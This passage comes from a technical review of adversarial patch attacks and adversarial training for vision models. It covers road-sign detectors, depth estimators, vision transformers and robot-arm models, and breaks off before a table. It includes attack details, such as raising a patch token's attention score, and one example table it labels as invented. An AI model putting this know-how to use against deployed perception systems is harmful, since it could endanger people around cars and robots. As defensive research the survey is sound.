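| One 10 by 20 | 88.3 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 23.5 |
| Two 10 by 20 | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.8 | 53.6 |

With two large patches, the attack on drawn signs succeeds almost every time, with or without adversarial training. On real signs, training cuts the success rate from 82.0% to 53.6%. The attack succeeds more often on drawn signs than on real ones in every case, as expected from the lower-bound argument, but most of the benefit of training does not show up in the tests on drawn signs.

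Lighting explains part of the gap. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, which left the patches at full contrast, the undefended Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 53.2% to 39.3%. Replacing the perspective transformation with simple scaling lowered it only to 49.9%. Many digital tests paste patches at full contrast, so they probably give the attacker an unrealistic advantage.

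The drawn signs also make the attack easier because the attacker optimises the patch on the same drawing that later appears in the test, whereas a patch for real signs has to work on many signs that differ in wear, colour and content. The gap between the two tests therefore reflects this difference as well as any effect of photography.

No fixed correction can convert the success rate on drawn signs into the rate on real ones. Against the undefended YOLOF, the smallest patch succeeded on all of the drawn small diamond signs and 89.0% of the real ones. On large diamond signs, it succeeded on 70.8% of the drawn signs and 4.0% of the real ones.

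### One patch for a class or for a single sign

The main attacks used a single patch for all signs in a class, much like a universal patch. Hingun and colleagues also tried an attack that makes a separate patch for each sign, based on exactly how the patch will look in that photograph. With 10 by 10 inch patches on REAP-S, this raised the success rate from 5.1% to 16.0% against the trained Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% against the trained DINO.

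For the trained YOLOF, it rose from 17.7% to 28.2%. The 17.7% conflicts with the 12.7% in the main results, but it matches the result for a different attack, RP2, which the paper's appendix lists separately. The main results used DPatch, the same attack used in training. If the 17.7% comes from RP2, then RP2 did more harm than DPatch, and the main results somewhat overstate the trained YOLOF's robustness.

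Hingun and colleagues treat the success rate of the separate patches as an upper limit for any other attack, which would be right if the search always found the strongest patch. But they cut the search from 1,000 steps to 100, which still took about a week on one graphics processor, and Rao and colleagues' longer attacks on CIFAR-10 showed that 100 steps can be far too few.

A real attacker probably falls somewhere between the two. A printed patch can't be fitted to one photograph, because a passing car's camera captures it from many distances and angles. But someone who wants to hide a particular stop sign doesn't need a patch that works on every stop sign, and can photograph that sign many times beforehand.

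Hingun and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may be enough to protect against patch attacks in the real world, though they call for more research before anyone relies on this. The benchmark makes their conclusion more plausible for small patches but doesn't test it directly, because every patch in the detector results was digital. The printed patches in the 44 photographs served only to check the rendering.

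### Patch training in front of a real camera

One test with printed patches involves models that estimate distance. In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to predict the distance to everything in a single photograph. An attacker can put a patch on the back of a car to make the car seem farther away, which could be dangerous if a self-driving system relies on the estimate.

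The training data contain no printed patches. Cheng and colleagues inserted a flat picture of a car into street photographs, at distances of 5 to 10 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees. The training attack could change up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount, and the pixels didn't have to form a connected patch. The network learned to estimate distances from pairs of slightly different views of the same street, without using measured distances. Accurate estimates make it possible to reconstruct one view from the other, so the training reduces the errors in that reconstruction.

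The table shows how far each attack shifted the estimated distance of the car, in metres, for the network Monodepth2. The test distances ranged from 5 to 30 metres.

| Attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 of the car's pixels | 4.71 | 0.18 |
| 1/10 | 6.08 | 0.25 |
| 1/5 | 8.83 | 0.34 |
| 1/3 | 9.99 | 0.52 |
| Central patch on 1/10 of the car | 2.71 | 0.39 |

The training carried over well to attacks on more than three times as many pixels. It also removed 86% of the error caused by a connected patch, compared with 96% for loose pixels covering the same area. The other network, DepthHints, was already fairly resistant to the patch, and training reduced its error only from 0.70 to 0.46 metres.

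Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) extended these tests in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*. The viewing angle in training made little difference. Against attacks on a tenth of the pixels, a network trained only on views from straight behind the car had an error of 0.27 metres, compared with 0.25 metres for one trained on angles up to 30 degrees, even though the test included the wider angles.

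Distance mattered more. Training at 5 to 10 metres gave better results over the whole test range than training at 5 to 30 metres. Cheng and colleagues explain that distant objects occupy few pixels, so attacks on them are weak and the network learns little from them. Training only at 5 metres was also worse, because the pattern never appeared at other sizes. Training on the full range of realistic conditions is therefore not always best.

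Changing the object had a larger effect. The training used one black car and removed 96% of the error for that car, but between 64% and 85% for three other cars and a traffic barrier. The resistance therefore depends partly on the object under attack, and testing only on the training object would overstate it.

Cheng and colleagues attached a printed patch from an earlier attack to the back of a real car and filmed it while driving. Without adversarial training, the network's output has a hole where part of the car should be. The hole disappears after adversarial training. They show this in pictures and a video, but give no error figures or frame count. They also don't say whether they optimised the patch again for the trained network. If they didn't, the test shows only that the network resists a patch that wasn't optimised against it.

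Li and colleagues' test of PBCAT has similar gaps. They ran their PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN on four videos, filmed indoors and outdoors, of people wearing the two kinds of adversarial clothing from their digital tests. The undefended detector often missed the people, while the trained one found them "in most frames", though Li and colleagues give no numbers. The teams behind the clothing attacks had supplied the videos, so the patterns were almost certainly optimised on other detectors, whereas the attacker in the digital tests optimised the clothing against the PBCAT detector itself. The videos show that some of the protection survives real fabric and movement, but probably against an easier attack than in the digital tests.

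Bagley and colleagues note that real-world tests of patches are usually limited and qualitative, largely because making and testing patches repeatably takes a lot of work. They show the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, which avoids reprinting patches and relying on people to hold the same pose. This makes results easier to compare, but it replaces the printer's colour errors with those of a screen.

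### Printed tests of other defences

More numbers are available for defences that find a patch and remove it. Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences on 540 frames showing 30 kinds of printed patch, photographed with a phone at up to 9 metres, from different angles and at five levels of light. One of the defences, Ad-YOLO, learns to detect patches as objects in their own right. Zheng and colleagues describe its training as adversarial but classify it as a patch-detection method.

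The patches were less effective at greater distances. Average precision rose from about 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres. Within 30 degrees of a straight-on view, the defences scored 30% to 50% lower than at other angles, presumably because the camera could see the whole patch. Averaging over all angles can therefore make a defence look good if the patch is barely visible in many of the views. With only 18 frames for each kind of patch, the photographs also can't cover every combination of distance, angle and light.

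Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well on real photographs too. The clear exception was PAD, which had been among the best against digital patches. It still found and removed the patches in the photographs, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, so the detector still missed those people.

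## Vision transformers and the token grid

Most of the patch-trained networks described so far are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into a fixed grid of square tiles, called tokens. A patch can line up with this grid or straddle its lines, so a test patch can also differ from the training patches in its alignment with the grid.

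### From tiles to attention

*STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the usual vision transformer design. With tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens. The network turns each token's 768 colour values into a list of numbers called an embedding, then adds information about the token's position. It also adds an extra "class token", from which it usually predicts the label at the end.

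Each layer then mixes the tokens by a calculation called attention. From every embedding, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three more lists of numbers. The score Z for tokens i and j is larger the better the query of i matches the key of j. The network turns the scores into weights α and uses them to average the values v:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

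Even in the first layer, a token can therefore take in information from the far side of the image.

The exponential lets one large score dominate. If all 197 scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.5%. If an attacker raises one token's score by 5, its weight rises to 43%. If they raise it by 10, its weight rises to 99%.

A single token can draw attention from all the others at once. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain that the queries often lie close together and far from the keys. Moving one key towards the queries raises its attention score with all of them.

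Ordinary PGD mostly fails to exploit this weakness. In the transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added a term to the attack that directly raises the scores of the patch's token. They tested it on undefended models, with a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fell from 85.0% without a patch to 3.1% with ordinary PGD and 0.1% with the extra term.

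The term made a much larger difference on DETR, a detector that puts a transformer on top of a convolutional network. A corner patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the mean AP of one undefended version from 54.4% to 31.8% with the ordinary attack and to 2.1% with the extra term. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so the drop in AP came from objects elsewhere in the image.

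Adversarial training with ordinary PGD may therefore show a transformer only patches that barely exploit its main weakness. The extra term is also easy to get wrong. When Lovisotto and colleagues left out a step that rescales the queries and keys, ViT-B kept 81.6% accuracy and would have looked robust.

### How much damage one token does

Three other papers attacked whole tokens. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) made the most careful comparison with convolutional networks, because it trained both with the same settings. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) attacked the token where the loss had the largest gradient. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) chose the token that received the most attention in the fifth layer.

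The table shows the percentage of images each network still classified correctly when the attacker controlled one token for a transformer (ViT or DeiT), or an image square of the same size for a convolutional network (ResNet).

| Source | Training | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Undefended | DeiT-small: 38.5 | ResNet-50: 69.4 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Undefended | DeiT: 17.3 | ResNet-50: 19.9 |
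| Fu, Zhang and colleagues | Undefended | DeiT-S: 6.3 | ResNet-50: 24.0 |
| Fu, Zhang and colleagues | Undefended | DeiT-Ti: 4.0 | ResNet-18: 12.7 |
| Fu, Zhang and colleagues | Faint whole-image noise | DeiT-Ti: 22.5 | ResNet-18: 23.5 |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Undefended | ViT-B: 0.1 | ResNet-50: 49.0 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Gu and colleagues counted only images that both networks classified correctly without a patch, and averaged over many patch positions instead of picking the worst one. Joshi and colleagues used just 300 images, so their gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 is about eight images.

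None of these networks had been trained on patches. Training on faint noise helped DeiT-Ti against one corrupted token, but its accuracy fell to 6.3% with two and 0.7% with four. The noise-trained ResNet-18's accuracy was 11.6% in the two-token test and 2.7% in the four-token test.

Vision transformers handle damaged tokens well unless the damage is optimised to fool them. When Gu and colleagues applied severe noise, blur and other ordinary corruptions to 96 of the 196 tokens, DeiT-small misclassified only 7.4% of the images. With one optimised token instead, it misclassified 61.5%. Under the same attack, an attention-free network that divides the image in the same way misclassified only 31.4%, about the same as a ResNet, which suggests that attention causes most of the vulnerability.

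### The alignment arithmetic

A 16 by 16 patch that lines up with the grid replaces one whole token. Moved 8 pixels to the right and 8 pixels down, it covers a quarter of each of four tokens. In general, a patch of side s that starts p pixels past a grid line alters this many tokens in that direction:

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + s}{16} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Multiplying the counts for the two directions gives the total:

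| Patch | Shift from the grid | Tokens altered | Tokens fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 16 by 16 | 8 pixels in one direction | 2 | 0 |
| 16 by 16 | 8 pixels in both directions | 4 | 0 |
| 32 by 32 | None | 4 | 4 |
| 32 by 32 | 8 pixels in one direction | 6 | 2 |
| 32 by 32 | 8 pixels in both directions | 9 | 1 |

A patch rarely lines up exactly with the token grid unless someone places it that way. A 16 by 16 patch fits into a 224 by 224 image in 43,681 positions, and only 196 of them (0.4%) line up with the grid. In 87% of all positions, the patch alters four tokens.

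A training recipe can easily miss these cases. If every training patch starts at a multiple of 16 pixels, the shift is always zero, and the network never sees a patch that covers only part of a token. That would happen if a defender simply reused the whole-token attacks of Gu, Joshi or Fu and their colleagues for training. More generally, a search that starts at the edge of the image and moves in steps of t pixels produces this many different shifts in each direction:

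$$\frac{16}{\gcd(t, 16)}$$

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor. Steps of 16 pixels produce one shift and steps of 8 produce two. Wu and colleagues used 5-pixel steps on faces, which would produce all 16 shifts, and 2-pixel steps on road signs, which would produce only the eight even shifts.

Larger training patches can close part of this gap. If a transformer withstands every 32 by 32 patch that starts at a multiple of 16 pixels, it must also withstand a 16 by 16 patch at any alignment, because every patch up to 17 by 17 (32 − 16 + 1) fits inside one of those squares. This does not guarantee that it withstands a 32 by 32 patch shifted by 8 pixels, because no training square contains that patch.

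### Experiments with shifted patches

In one of two tests of shifted patches on undefended transformers, Gu and colleagues optimised 16 by 16 patches at random positions without aligning them to the token grid. These patches still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, compared with 61.5% for aligned patches.

In the other test, they optimised a patch on the grid, then moved it without re-optimising it. The table shows how often (in percent) the moved patch still fooled the network, for moves in one direction.

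| Network | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| DeiT-tiny | 2.5 | 29.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Moving a finished patch by one pixel ruined it on both kinds of network. Moving it by a whole token restored some of its effect only on the transformers, because its pixels then filled another token in exactly the same way. Gu and colleagues call such patches "highly effective", which overstates the 8.4% success rate on DeiT-small. They found the same pattern with patches of 112 by 112 pixels. On DeiT-small, these worked about 5% of the time after a move of 4 pixels and about 35% after a move of 16.

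Freshly optimised patches do less harm when they are not aligned with the token grid, for reasons that aren't obvious. Gu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controls only part of a token has less influence on attention. Lovisotto and colleagues' tests with smaller patches inside one token fit this explanation. ViT-B's accuracy was 0.1% when the patch filled the token, 22.3% at 10 by 10 pixels and 50.1% at 8 by 8.

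But partial control of four tokens can do more harm than almost full control of one, provided the attacker can choose the tokens and the pixels. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues let an attacker change 0.5% of an image's pixels, or nearly one token's worth. DeiT-S kept 7.9% accuracy when all of these pixels were in one token and 3.6% when they were spread over four. A shifted square doesn't allow that choice, because its four tokens must be neighbours and it can cover only one corner of each.

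Alignment should matter less for larger patches, because a square at least 31 pixels wide covers at least one whole token wherever it lands. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) trained a generator to make universal patches that work at random positions on undefended transformers. On ViT-B, patches of 48 by 48 pixels produced the intended wrong label 6.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% at 64 by 64 and 97.1% at 80 by 80. At these sizes, a patch that is off the grid in both directions fully covers 4, 9 and 16 tokens. Covering more whole tokens may explain part of the increase, alongside the usual advantages of a larger patch.

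The patch's position in the image matters less for transformers than for convolutional networks. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch from the corner to the centre and optimised it again, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's hardly changed (0.1% and 0.2%). Both positions were aligned with the token grid. A test that only moves the patch between aligned positions could therefore miss the effect of shifting it off the grid, which matters more for a transformer.

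### Transformers trained against patches

There are few published examples of patch-trained transformers. DN-DETR and DINO, two of the patch-trained detectors discussed earlier, contain transformers, but these take their input from a convolutional network. Their tokens come from overlapping areas of the image, so the arithmetic for separate tiles doesn't apply directly.

The clearest examples are robot-control models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce movements. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained the image encoder of one such model, OpenVLA. The encoder E turns an image x into token embeddings. The training compares it with the original encoder E₀ and minimises

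$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(x) - E_0(x)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(x') - E_0(x)\rVert^2$$

where x′ is the image with a patch. The first term preserves the encoder's output on clean images, and the second makes its output on patched images match the clean one. The attack changes a universal patch by one gradient step before each weight update, and replaces it with random noise every 1,000 updates so that the encoder doesn't overfit to one pattern.

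The test used simulated tasks such as moving objects with a robot arm. The table shows the robot's failure rate in percent, averaged over four groups of tasks. The averages and recovered shares (the part of the damage that training undoes) are calculated from the published results.

| Patch | Before training | After training | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 | – |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 | 0.91 |
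| EDPA (the training attack) | 100.0 | 65.8 | 0.46 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 | 0.50 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 | 0.26 |

After training, a patch of random noise did almost no harm, but optimised patches still made the robot fail on most tasks. The training carried over fully to UPA, an attack it hadn't used, but much less to UADA. Xu and colleagues don't say in the main text whether they optimised the test patches again on the trained encoder. If they didn't re-optimise them, the trained model may be less robust than it appears in the table.

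Every patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image, so the experiment doesn't test new sizes. Because 50 isn't a multiple of 14 or 16, two common token widths, the patch always covers some tokens only partly. Training must therefore have included partly covered tokens, but the results don't compare different alignments between the patch and the token grid.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also trains only OpenVLA's image encoder. It adds a loss term that keeps the attention that determines the robot's movements where it would be without a patch. The paper's attack, which draws this attention to the patch, made the original model fail on every simulated task. After training, the model failed on 28.6% of tasks on average, with failure rates from 14.2% to 56.8% across the four task groups.

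Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tested a real robot arm with printed patches between 5 and 20 centimetres wide. Average success under attack rose from 23.0% to 65.0%, which is better evidence than the videos and pictures available for most patch-trained models. In simulation, the patches again covered 5% of the image. They placed these patches at random, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and scaled them by up to 10%. Random placement produces nearly every alignment with the token grid, but an average over placements could hide one that works especially well for the attacker.

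Patch training seems even rarer for models that combine images and language without controlling a robot. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes several ways to adversarially train CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, but a model that resists other attacks may not resist patches. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* tested five small vision-language models that can locate a person in an image, none of which were trained against patches. The test counted only people the model still found when a grey square replaced the patch. Adversarial patches made the vision-language models miss 9.2% to 57.7% of these people, and made six detectors miss 18.2% to 78.3%.

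### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a test in which they trained a transformer on patches at some alignments with the token grid and attacked it at others. Results on undefended models show that alignment affects the attack, but they don't show whether the benefit of patch training depends on alignment.

A direct test would use 32 by 32 patches and a transformer with 16-pixel tokens. Researchers would train one copy on patches that start only at multiples of 16 pixels and another on patches that start at any pixel, using the same images and number of attack steps for both. They would then attack both copies, and an undefended one, with patches shifted by 0, 1, 4 and 8 pixels in each direction. They would need to optimise the patches again at every shift, using long attacks both with and without the attention term.

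The recovered shares of the two trained copies would be more informative than their accuracies, because shifting a patch may change how much it harms any transformer. If the shares are similar on the grid but the first copy recovers much less at a shift of 8 pixels, its robustness depends on the alignments it trained on. The researchers could also try shifted 16 by 16 patches, which all fit inside the first copy's training squares. If the first copy failed against these patches, the likely cause would be a weak training attack rather than the new alignment.

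## Tolerance of occlusion or recognition of patch patterns

A model trained against patches can fail on a new patch because the patch hides something the model needs or because the model hasn't learned to discount the pattern, and its score under attack doesn't separate these two causes.

### Splitting the loss

A neutral occluder can separate these two causes. If a grey or random-valued square goes exactly where the patch was, the accuracy lost under attack splits into two parts:

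$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{patch}} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{neutral}}) + (A_{\text{neutral}} - A_{\text{patch}})$$

The first bracket measures the effect of hiding part of the image, and the second measures the added effect of the optimised pattern. The occluder has to match the patch's size, shape and position on every image, because an attack that searches for harmful positions also finds places where covering the image is harmful even without the pattern.

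The accuracies in this example are invented:

| Model | No patch | Neutral occluder | Familiar pattern | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90 | 78 | 10 | 10 |
| Model A | 90 | 87 | 82 | 80 |
| Model B | 90 | 78 | 82 | 25 |

Model A tolerates occlusion and Model B recognises patches, but the usual test doesn't distinguish them because both lose 8 points to the familiar pattern. For Model A, 3 of those points come from occlusion and 5 from the pattern. Model B loses 12 points to a plain square but only 8 when the square carries the familiar pattern, so it must be using the pattern. With a new pattern, Model A loses 10 points and Model B loses 65, of which 53 come from the pattern.

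To classify a patched image correctly, a model has to manage without the pixels the patch hides and ignore the patch itself. A grey square mainly tests the first ability, because it contains little evidence for any class. A model could therefore do well on grey squares and still be fooled by a patch that contains strong evidence for "toaster".

### Training on occluders without an attack

Training on plain occluders gives hardly any protection against adversarial patches, which suggests that coping with hidden pixels is not enough to replace adversarial training. In a 2020 study by Rao and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained on random-valued squares had a 99.7% error rate against adversarial patches at random positions, compared with 100.0% for the undefended network.

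Lee and colleagues found much the same with a detector in 2025. They trained a version of YOLOv5 with images altered to prepare it for common occlusions, including some in which Gaussian noise replaced part of the picture. Patches optimised on this version had an average attack success rate of 59.3%, compared with 60.0% for patches optimised on the ordinary version.

Both accounts can explain these failures. The models had never seen an optimised pattern, so they couldn't have learned to recognise one. They may also have learned to tolerate missing pixels but not to ignore misleading ones.

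Training with random occluders may not even make a network very tolerant of missing pixels, because the occluders often miss the parts of the image that matter. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, studied this problem in PatchCleanser, the certified defence that covers parts of the image with blank masks. PatchCleanser can certify an image only if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. Networks are usually trained for this on images with two blank squares at random positions. Saha, Yu and colleagues noticed that such networks still misclassified some masked images in which the object remained recognisable.

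They therefore trained on the most harmful masks they could find:

1. Cover the 224 by 224 image with each of nine masks in turn, each 100 by 100 pixels, and keep the mask that gives the highest loss.
2. Add each of the other eight masks to the one already in place, and again keep the worst.
3. Train the network on the image with both masks.

This takes 17 forward passes per image, instead of 45 for trying every combination. With these nine masks, the certified accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet rose from 52.5% to 57.7% against patches covering 3% of the image. The paper's main result is a rise from 58.1% to 62.3%.

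No adversarial pattern appears in this training, so the gain must come from better tolerance of missing pixels. The result also shows that training with badly placed masks helps more than training with randomly placed ones. But PatchCleanser benefits from that tolerance because one of its masks hides the patch, and a network trained this way might still fail if the patch stayed in view. Rao and colleagues' control used random positions, so it doesn't show how well a network would do after training on plain squares in the worst positions. Testing such a network would show how much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from position alone.

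### Why accuracy on clean images doesn't settle it

Patch training didn't lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images lie so far from clean ones that training on them doesn't affect how the network handles clean images. They add that the patches may act as a regulariser, discouraging overfitting.

Good clean accuracy after patch training could mean that a network recognises patches and handles patched images separately, but it also fits tolerance of occlusion. Covering part of a training image seems to do little harm to clean accuracy, whatever the square contains. The network trained on random-valued squares had the same clean error, 9.1%, as the one trained on randomly placed adversarial patches. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), whose defence shows a network partly covered images at test time, also reports that training on covered images hardly changes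 clean accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 network reached 92.5% on uncovered images with or without such training.

Some results on new sizes and shapes don't show whether a model tolerates occlusion or recognises patch patterns. Wu and colleagues' face networks withstood squares larger than their training rectangles, but similar optimisation produced both, so the patterns may have looked similar. Detectors trained only on square patches failed against adversarial clothing, which hides more of the body and has a different pattern.

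### When a patch makes a sign easier to find

One detector in REAP, the 2022 road-sign benchmark, did better on signs with patches than on signs without them. Neither tolerance of occlusion nor recognition of patch patterns, in its simple form, predicts this. A model that ignores whatever covers an object should do about as well with a patch as without one, but not better.

Hingun and colleagues saw this with their patch-trained DINO. The table shows the percentage of signs the model missed or mislabelled, including on REAP-S, the simpler version of the benchmark.

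| Test | No patch | One 10 by 10 inch patch | One 10 by 20 | Two 10 by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP, real signs | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| REAP-S, real signs | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Drawn signs | 5.8 | 24.1 | 34.7 | 52.9 |

The training that Hingun and colleagues used could plausibly cause the overfitting they suspect. It puts patches on signs, and they don't describe putting any elsewhere. If no patch ever appears on a wall or a tree, a patch is perfect evidence of a sign, and it may be easier to spot than a faded sign in the distance. The training loss rewards the detector for using any evidence that works, so the detector could learn to rely on the patch.

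Leaving some signs without patches stops the detector from relying on a patch to find a sign, but it doesn't remove this clue, because every patch is still on a sign. Putting some training patches on empty background would remove the clue. Testing the finished detector on background patches would also be worthwhile, because a detector that uses this clue might report signs where someone has put a sticker on a wall.

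Drawn signs complicate this explanation. The detector missed more of them when they carried patches, although the patches should have been just as good a clue. Perhaps a patch helps the detector as a clue but hurts it as an attack, and the attack outweighs the clue on drawn signs because it is stronger there.

### Checks for misleading gradients

The good scores could also mean that the attack failed because the detector's gradients were misleading. Hingun and colleagues checked this in several ways, mostly using 10 by 10 inch patches on REAP-S. If the gradients are misleading, patches made on another model may work better than those made on the detector itself. The table shows the results for the trained DINO in percent.

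| Patch | Attack success rate | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.7 |
| One per class, made on this detector | 0.1 | 75.1 |
| One per sign, made on this detector | 2.7 | 63.7 |
| Made on the undefended DINO | 0.0 | 79.6 |
| Made on the trained Faster R-CNN | 0.1 | 76.5 |
| Made on the trained YOLOF | 0.2 | 76.1 |
| Made on drawn signs | 0.4 | 72.7 |

None of the patches from elsewhere did much harm. Giving the attacker a separate patch for each sign helped the attack, as expected, but random noise and colour changes during the attack made no difference. Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the robustness is real, but they call for more research because the result surprised them.

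These checks are less reassuring for the trained Faster R-CNN. Patches made on the trained YOLOF succeeded against it 7.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for patches made on the Faster R-CNN itself. The difference is small, but it is the warning sign this comparison is meant to detect.

The AP column is also good evidence that patches help DINO find signs. Patches from four sources, none of which used DINO's own gradients, raised its AP by 7 to 14 points. DINO must therefore be responding to something these patches have in common, which could be their texture or just the presence of a rectangle on the sign. A test with a plain grey sticker could distinguish these explanations, but Hingun and colleagues don't report one.

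### A patch over the whole sign

Hingun and colleagues also tried a 50 by 50 inch patch, larger than any of the signs. It fooled the other five detectors, including the undefended DINO, more than 99% of the time, but fooled the trained DINO only 66% of the time. Because this patch covers a sign's whole face, the trained DINO can't be relying on a part of the face that is still visible.

The attack succeeded on 2.0% of small diamond signs and 94.5% of large ones, and on 7.8% of small rectangles and 100% of large ones. The detector apparently still recognised the shape but usually chose the smaller class. Hingun and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely heavily on outlines, although they say the attack may have failed to find the best patch. On the main benchmark, where many signs share a shape, the attack succeeded 78% of the time.

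A detector that relies on outlines has a kind of tolerance, since it can ignore what is on the face of the sign. But the outline is a poor basis for reading a speed limit, because the number is on the face.

These results make "label leaking" a less likely explanation. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) uses this term for when an adversarial pattern reveals the correct label, which can happen because the attacker uses that label to make the pattern. It reports that networks trained on faint noise from a one-step attack were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The effect vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns were less predictable. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack didn't use the true labels.

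The detector in the REAP test probably learned that a patch indicates a sign, but not which class of sign. Each class had its own patch, so the detector could in principle have used the pattern to identify the class. However, it still confused small and large diamonds, even though their patches differed.

### Reading the box off the patch

A patch can also reveal where an object's edges are, because training code usually sets the patch's size and position from the true bounding box. For example, a patch that is always placed in the middle of the box shows where the box's centre is.

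Li and colleagues vary the patch's position in PBCAT for this reason, but the patch's size still indicates the size of the person's bounding box. PBCAT cuts each patch from a square whose side is always about 28% of the box's diagonal, so a square 45 pixels wide means a diagonal of about 159 pixels. People standing upright have similar proportions, so a detector could estimate the box's width and height from the size of the square alone. Randomly varying the ratio of patch size to box size would remove this clue too.

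It isn't clear how much a detector would gain from this. PBCAT's component tests don't include a version with fixed positions, and the finished Faster R-CNN shows no sign of DINO's anomaly. Its AP50 was 95.4% on clean photographs and 77.6% against the worn patch. Still, a detector trained with patches of a fixed relative size is worth testing with other sizes, because an unexpected size could lead it to draw the wrong box.

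Classifiers don't have this problem because they don't predict bounding boxes. The presence of a patch also doesn't help them identify the class, as long as patches are equally common on images of every class.

### Plain noise and fresh patterns

Lee and colleagues' results come closest to the split in the invented example. They tested their patch-trained YOLOv5 with the 50 training patches, freshly optimised patches and random noise. The table shows attack success rates in percent. For the undefended detector, the optimised patches are the same 50 training patches.

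| Detector | Random noise | The 50 training patches | Freshly optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 52.5 | 62.1 | – |
| Patch-trained | 17.8 | 16.2 | 58.8 |

Familiar patterns harmed the trained detector slightly less than noise did, while new patterns added 41.0 points. This result looks a lot like Model B.

The large improvement against noise seems to suggest tolerance of occlusion instead, and Lee and colleagues describe it as greater robustness to general occlusion. There are two reasons to doubt this. Their patches all started as Gaussian noise, so a square of noise may resemble a weak version of the training patches. The detector's AP with noise patches was also about 75%, far above its score on clean images, as it was with the training patches. Tolerance of occlusion can't explain a higher score than on clean images. Grey squares or photographs of ordinary objects would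 have made a better control.

Whatever the detector learned about noise gave it almost no protection against a new pattern. A detector that could ignore anything covering an object would have resisted both the noise and the new pattern.

Training on a fixed set of patches makes a network likely to memorise them, and other training methods do better. Rao and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network classified more than half of the images correctly against newly optimised patches, so it can't simply have memorised particular ones. But it could have learned to discount a texture the patches share, because similar attacks produced the training and test patches.

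The best evidence for real tolerance of occlusion comes from the Tiny ImageNet networks that Metzen and colleagues trained on universal patches started from photographs. Occlusion and pattern together reduced their accuracy by only 6 points in the worst case, even though the attacks included smooth patterns. The network trained on a single evolving patch lost far more, so what a model learns seems to depend largely on the variety of patterns in training.

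A study of a different task, telling patched images from clean ones, shows how easily classifiers can learn the patterns of familiar patches without generalizing well to new ones. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from VGG16 or a vision transformer. The best combination of classifier and features was about 99% accurate on familiar patches. When they trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best combination averaged 79.9% on COCO images and 76.9% on ImageNet. The type of classifier that did best on familiar patches was among those that lost the most accuracy on new ones.

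The study shows that a network's features can make a familiar patch easy to detect, which adversarial training could exploit. Its models only detect patches, so it doesn't directly test whether a patch-trained network can still recognise the object.

### Networks built to tolerate occlusion

In 2020, Cosgrove and colleagues took networks designed to recognise partly hidden objects and, without any adversarial training, tested them against patches.

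These networks, called CompNets, replace the last layers of VGG16 with a model of which features usually appear where on each kind of object. A second model describes features from random pictures that don't contain the objects. The network treats a position as covered, and leaves it out of the decision, if the second model explains the features there better than the first. It can therefore ignore misleading pixels as well as missing ones.

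The table shows attack success rates in percent on PASCAL3D+, a set of object photographs. The attack chooses textures and positions without gradients. Training for the patch-trained VGG16 used Rao and colleagues' code.

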